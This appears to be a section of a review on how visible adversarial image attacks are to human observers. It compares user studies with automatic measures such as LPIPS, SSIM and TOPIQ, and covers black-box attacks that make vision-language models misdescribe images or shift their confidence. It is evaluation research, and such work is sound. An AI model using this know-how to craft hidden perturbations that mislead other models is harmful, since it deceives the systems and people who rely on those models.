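| cAdv | Colours of some regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colours of each region | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

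Every attack fails, and even the smallest gap is five times the margin. Participants also rated unaltered photographs lower when the edits were harder to find. In the AdvPP study, these ratings averaged 0.59, compared with about 1 in most of the other studies, and participants took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. They seem to have become suspicious of every image. Ratings of attacked images are therefore hard to interpret without ratings of unaltered ones from the same study.

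These results may overstate how noticeable the attacks are. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that their robust classifier may have forced the attacks to make more obvious changes than an ordinary one would have. But the results may also understate how noticeable the two attacks with the smallest gaps are, because participants rated only images that had fooled the classifier. These two attacks rarely fooled it, and their few successes may have come from photographs that needed little alteration.

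### Why automatic measures disagreed with the ratings

Fazlija and colleagues also ranked the first six attacks by a combination of eight automatic measures. The order was almost the reverse of the human ranking. NCF, the attack that people found easiest to spot, came first, while AdvPP and ACA came last.

Part of this reversal may come from the number of images. Most of the eight measures compare the full set of attacked images with the full set of originals. One of them, the Fréchet distance, compares the averages and spreads of the two sets' deep network features, and tends to be too high for small sets. The distance was 147 for NCF, which had about 2,700 successful images, and 1,865 for AdvPP, which had about 240. Across the six attacks, it mostly rose as the number of images fell, so an attack could score well simply because it succeeded often.

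A second analysis avoids this problem by scoring each image separately. It uses fifteen measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, to compare each attacked image with its original. The table gives the best measure for each attack and its rank correlation with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average number of ratings is calculated from the number of participants and the number of different images they rated.

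| Attack | Ratings per image | Best measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 10.4 | TOPIQ | 0.097 |
| SemAdv | 8.8 | TOPIQ | 0.459 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | PieAPP | 0.169 |
| ACA | 2.3 | TOPIQ | 0.135 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | TOPIQ | 0.267 |
| NCF | 1.7 | PSNR | 0.149 |

TOPIQ, a learned quality measure, agrees with people best overall, but even its agreement is mostly weak. LPIPS is not the best measure for any attack, and SSIM is the worst of the fifteen for SemAdv, at 0.071.

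Some of the correlations are low because the ratings are noisy. Each NCF image had fewer than two ratings on average, so one person can decide an image's score, and even an ideal measure would correlate weakly with the scores. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, and no measure's correlation with those ratings exceeded 0.1.

The tasks also differ, because all fifteen measures use the original image, which the participants did not have in front of them. If an attack repaints a white wall cream, the distance from the original may be large even though the picture looks real. The study is therefore strong evidence that these distances cannot predict whether a recoloured or regenerated photograph looks edited. It is much weaker evidence about small pixel changes viewed beside the original, where Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS worked well.

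Comparing attacks of different types is particularly risky. AdvPP and NCF have nearly the same average TOPIQ score, 0.359 and 0.346, but the gap in human ratings is about two and a half times as large for NCF as for AdvPP. The ranking of the fifteen measures also changes considerably between attacks. Even if LPIPS works for one type of change, its scores may mislead a researcher who compares that type with another.

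Fazlija and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Rating all 2,966 photographs in their dataset would cost about $4.90. The model rated at least 88% of the images from four attacks negatively, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. It was least reliable on AdvPP, one of the attacks that came closest to fooling people, though newer models may do better.

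### Four attacks with the same limit

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about norms. Its method, M-Attack-V2, perturbs a photograph so that a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, describes a different picture.

Ten people viewed 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. All 40 images were perturbed, but participants were told that exactly half were and asked to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. The table converts the ℓ1 and ℓ2 figures to levels out of 255, assuming they are averages per colour value, as their size implies. The last column gives the success rate against GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model.

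| Attack | Selected as perturbed | Average change (ℓ1) | Root-mean-square change (ℓ2) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 13.8 | 14.5 | 28% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.0 | 15.3 | 11% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 9.7 | 11.2 | 60% |
| M-Attack | 30% | 7.7 | 9.2 | 40% |

Each participant had to select half of the images, so the four percentages must average 50% however visible the perturbations are, which means they are not detection rates. Even if all 40 images had been obviously damaged, the least damaged could still have scored 30%.

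The test shows that the ℓ∞ limit is a poor guide to relative visibility, since it was the same for all four attacks. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are somewhat better guides, because they separate the two attacks that people selected most from the two they selected least. But both norms are larger for SSA-CWA than for AnyAttack, even though people selected AnyAttack much more often. M-Attack-V2's average change is about a quarter larger than M-Attack's, yet people selected the two almost equally often. With only ten participants, the test could easily have missed a small difference between them.

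It is less clear whether a visibility map would have predicted the results. AnyAttack may change smooth regions more than SSA-CWA does, which a map could capture. Or its perturbations may form a more conspicuous pattern, which a map with one value per pixel would miss. The attacks also differ in how they search for a perturbation, and the study did not measure where the changes were. A simple check could be to weight each perturbation by the σ-map and by GreedyFool's map, then compare how well the two totals predict which images people selected.

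The two least visible attacks were also the most successful, so a stronger attack is not necessarily easier to see.

### Cautious observers

Zhao and colleagues also showed participants 25 photographs perturbed by M-Attack-V2 and 25 unaltered ones, and asked them to label each as perturbed or clean. Participants identified 42% of the perturbed images when the limit was 16/255 and 27.4% when it was 8/255. The researchers conclude that 58% of the perturbed images pass the human check at 16/255.

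But participants also labelled very few clean images as perturbed, only 2% in the first case and 6.9% in the second. They may have said "perturbed" only when they were fairly sure. Signal detection theory separates this caution from the ability to tell the images apart:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here H is the share of perturbed images that people identify, F is the share of clean images that they wrongly call perturbed, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means that people cannot tell perturbed images from clean ones. In this test, d′ is 1.85 at 16/255 and 0.88 at 8/255.

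The same theory predicts that people shown one perturbed and one clean image, and asked to pick the perturbed one, would be right with probability $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$. This is about 90% at 16/255 and 73% at 8/255, compared with 50% for guessing. These estimates are rough because they treat the average of many people as a single observer and assume that people's impressions of both kinds of image vary equally. Still, they suggest that the perturbations at 16/255 are much easier to see than the 42% figure implies.

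The 4.2% identification rate in Dutta and Zhang's patch study may be low partly for the same reason.

### What an LPIPS score means

A raw LPIPS score means little without something familiar to compare it with. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compares its attack's average scores with those of two ordinary image operations. The attack changes how confident a vision-language model appears to be without changing its answer, and can alter each colour value by up to 8/255.

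| Change to the image | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Saving as JPEG at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| The attack | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

Both measures place the attack between the JPEG and the crop, about 90% of the way to the crop according to LPIPS but only 28% according to SSIM. SSIM compares pixels at the same position, so it heavily penalises a crop that moves every edge slightly. A researcher could call the attack about as large as a crop by reporting only LPIPS, or much smaller by reporting only SSIM.

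An operation can also be visible but harmless. Someone who switches between the original and the cropped version might see the picture jump, but would have no reason to find the cropped version suspicious on its own. The comparison with a crop places the attack's score in the range of everyday image processing, but people might still notice the attack because its noise looks nothing like a shifted edge.

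Averages also hide the worst cases. The average LPIPS was between 0.051 and 0.080 for every combination of model and test set, but one image reached 0.385, about five times the score of the crop. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the perturbations as small but say some are visible on close inspection.

Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. The average LPIPS in *RAID* is 0.09 at the same limit of 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. But *RAID* uses a different attack and mostly AI-generated images, and LPIPS also depends on which network supplies the features. Applying the same JPEG compression and cropping to each paper's images, and measuring the results with the same version of LPIPS, would make these scores easier to interpret.

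### How recent papers report visibility

Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers on unrestricted attacks either do not evaluate image quality or use only automatic measures. Some recent papers report several measures and are careful about what they claim.

Dai and colleagues report nine measures. Six compare each altered image with its original, two use only the altered image, and one compares whole collections of images. Different measures can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. With a limit of 16/255, the attack OPS has a much worse LPIPS score than PGD (0.293 compared with 0.155), but a better score on NIQE, which does not use the original (6.75 compared with 8.29). Lower is better on both. If a paper reported only one of these two scores, the choice of measure would determine which attack looked better hidden.

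PGD has a lower LPIPS than OPS, but it fools only 32% of images, compared with 96% for OPS. At equal fooling rates, the stronger attacks generally have lower LPIPS than PGD because they need smaller perturbations.

In one of these comparisons, PS Attack uses a fixed JND map of visibility, computed in advance. At a fooling rate of around 63%, its LPIPS is 0.320, compared with 0.042 for a modified version of OPS that uses no perceptual model and penalises only the largest change. The two attacks also search in different ways, so the map may not explain the gap. But a strong search with a small perturbation may hide an attack better than a weaker search with a map added. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are not the same as human perception and call for studies with people.

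*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) limits the largest change to each colour value while keeping the same budget for the total change. For one attack on ImageNet photographs, a cap of 4/255 lowered median LPIPS by about 68% and kept 95% of the original success rate. The paper also compares only images on which the attack succeeded both with and without the cap, so the lower distortion cannot come from a change in which images succeeded. It claims only that measured distortion is lower, not that people would fail to see the changes. *RAID* draws the same distinction and describes its perturbations at 16/255 and 32/255 as clearly measurable.

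A recent paper by Zhao and colleagues is less careful. It lists the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms under the heading "imperceptibility", although its observers selected AnyAttack's images more often than SSA-CWA's, the reverse of the order given by both norms.

### The σ-map and the learned map

Neither Croce and Hein nor *GreedyFool* tested their maps on observers, and the studies by Fezza, Laidlaw, Fazlija, Zhao and their colleagues did not include either map. Dutta and Zhang's study comes closer because its sensitivity formula is based on Croce and Hein's σ-map, but it did not test the formula separately from the rest of the attack. Fazlija and colleagues mention a 2020 study by Göpfert and colleagues on whether people notice spatially masked noise, but that study does not compare the two maps.

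A direct test would run one sparse attack three times: with no map, with the σ-map and with the learned map. The researchers would have to adjust the attack until all three versions fooled the classifier equally often, and use the same photographs for each so that no version had easier images. Participants could see each altered photograph beside its original and have to choose the altered one, so that reluctance to call a photograph altered would not lower the detection rate. At SCOOTER's price of £215 per attack, paying the participants would cost about £650.
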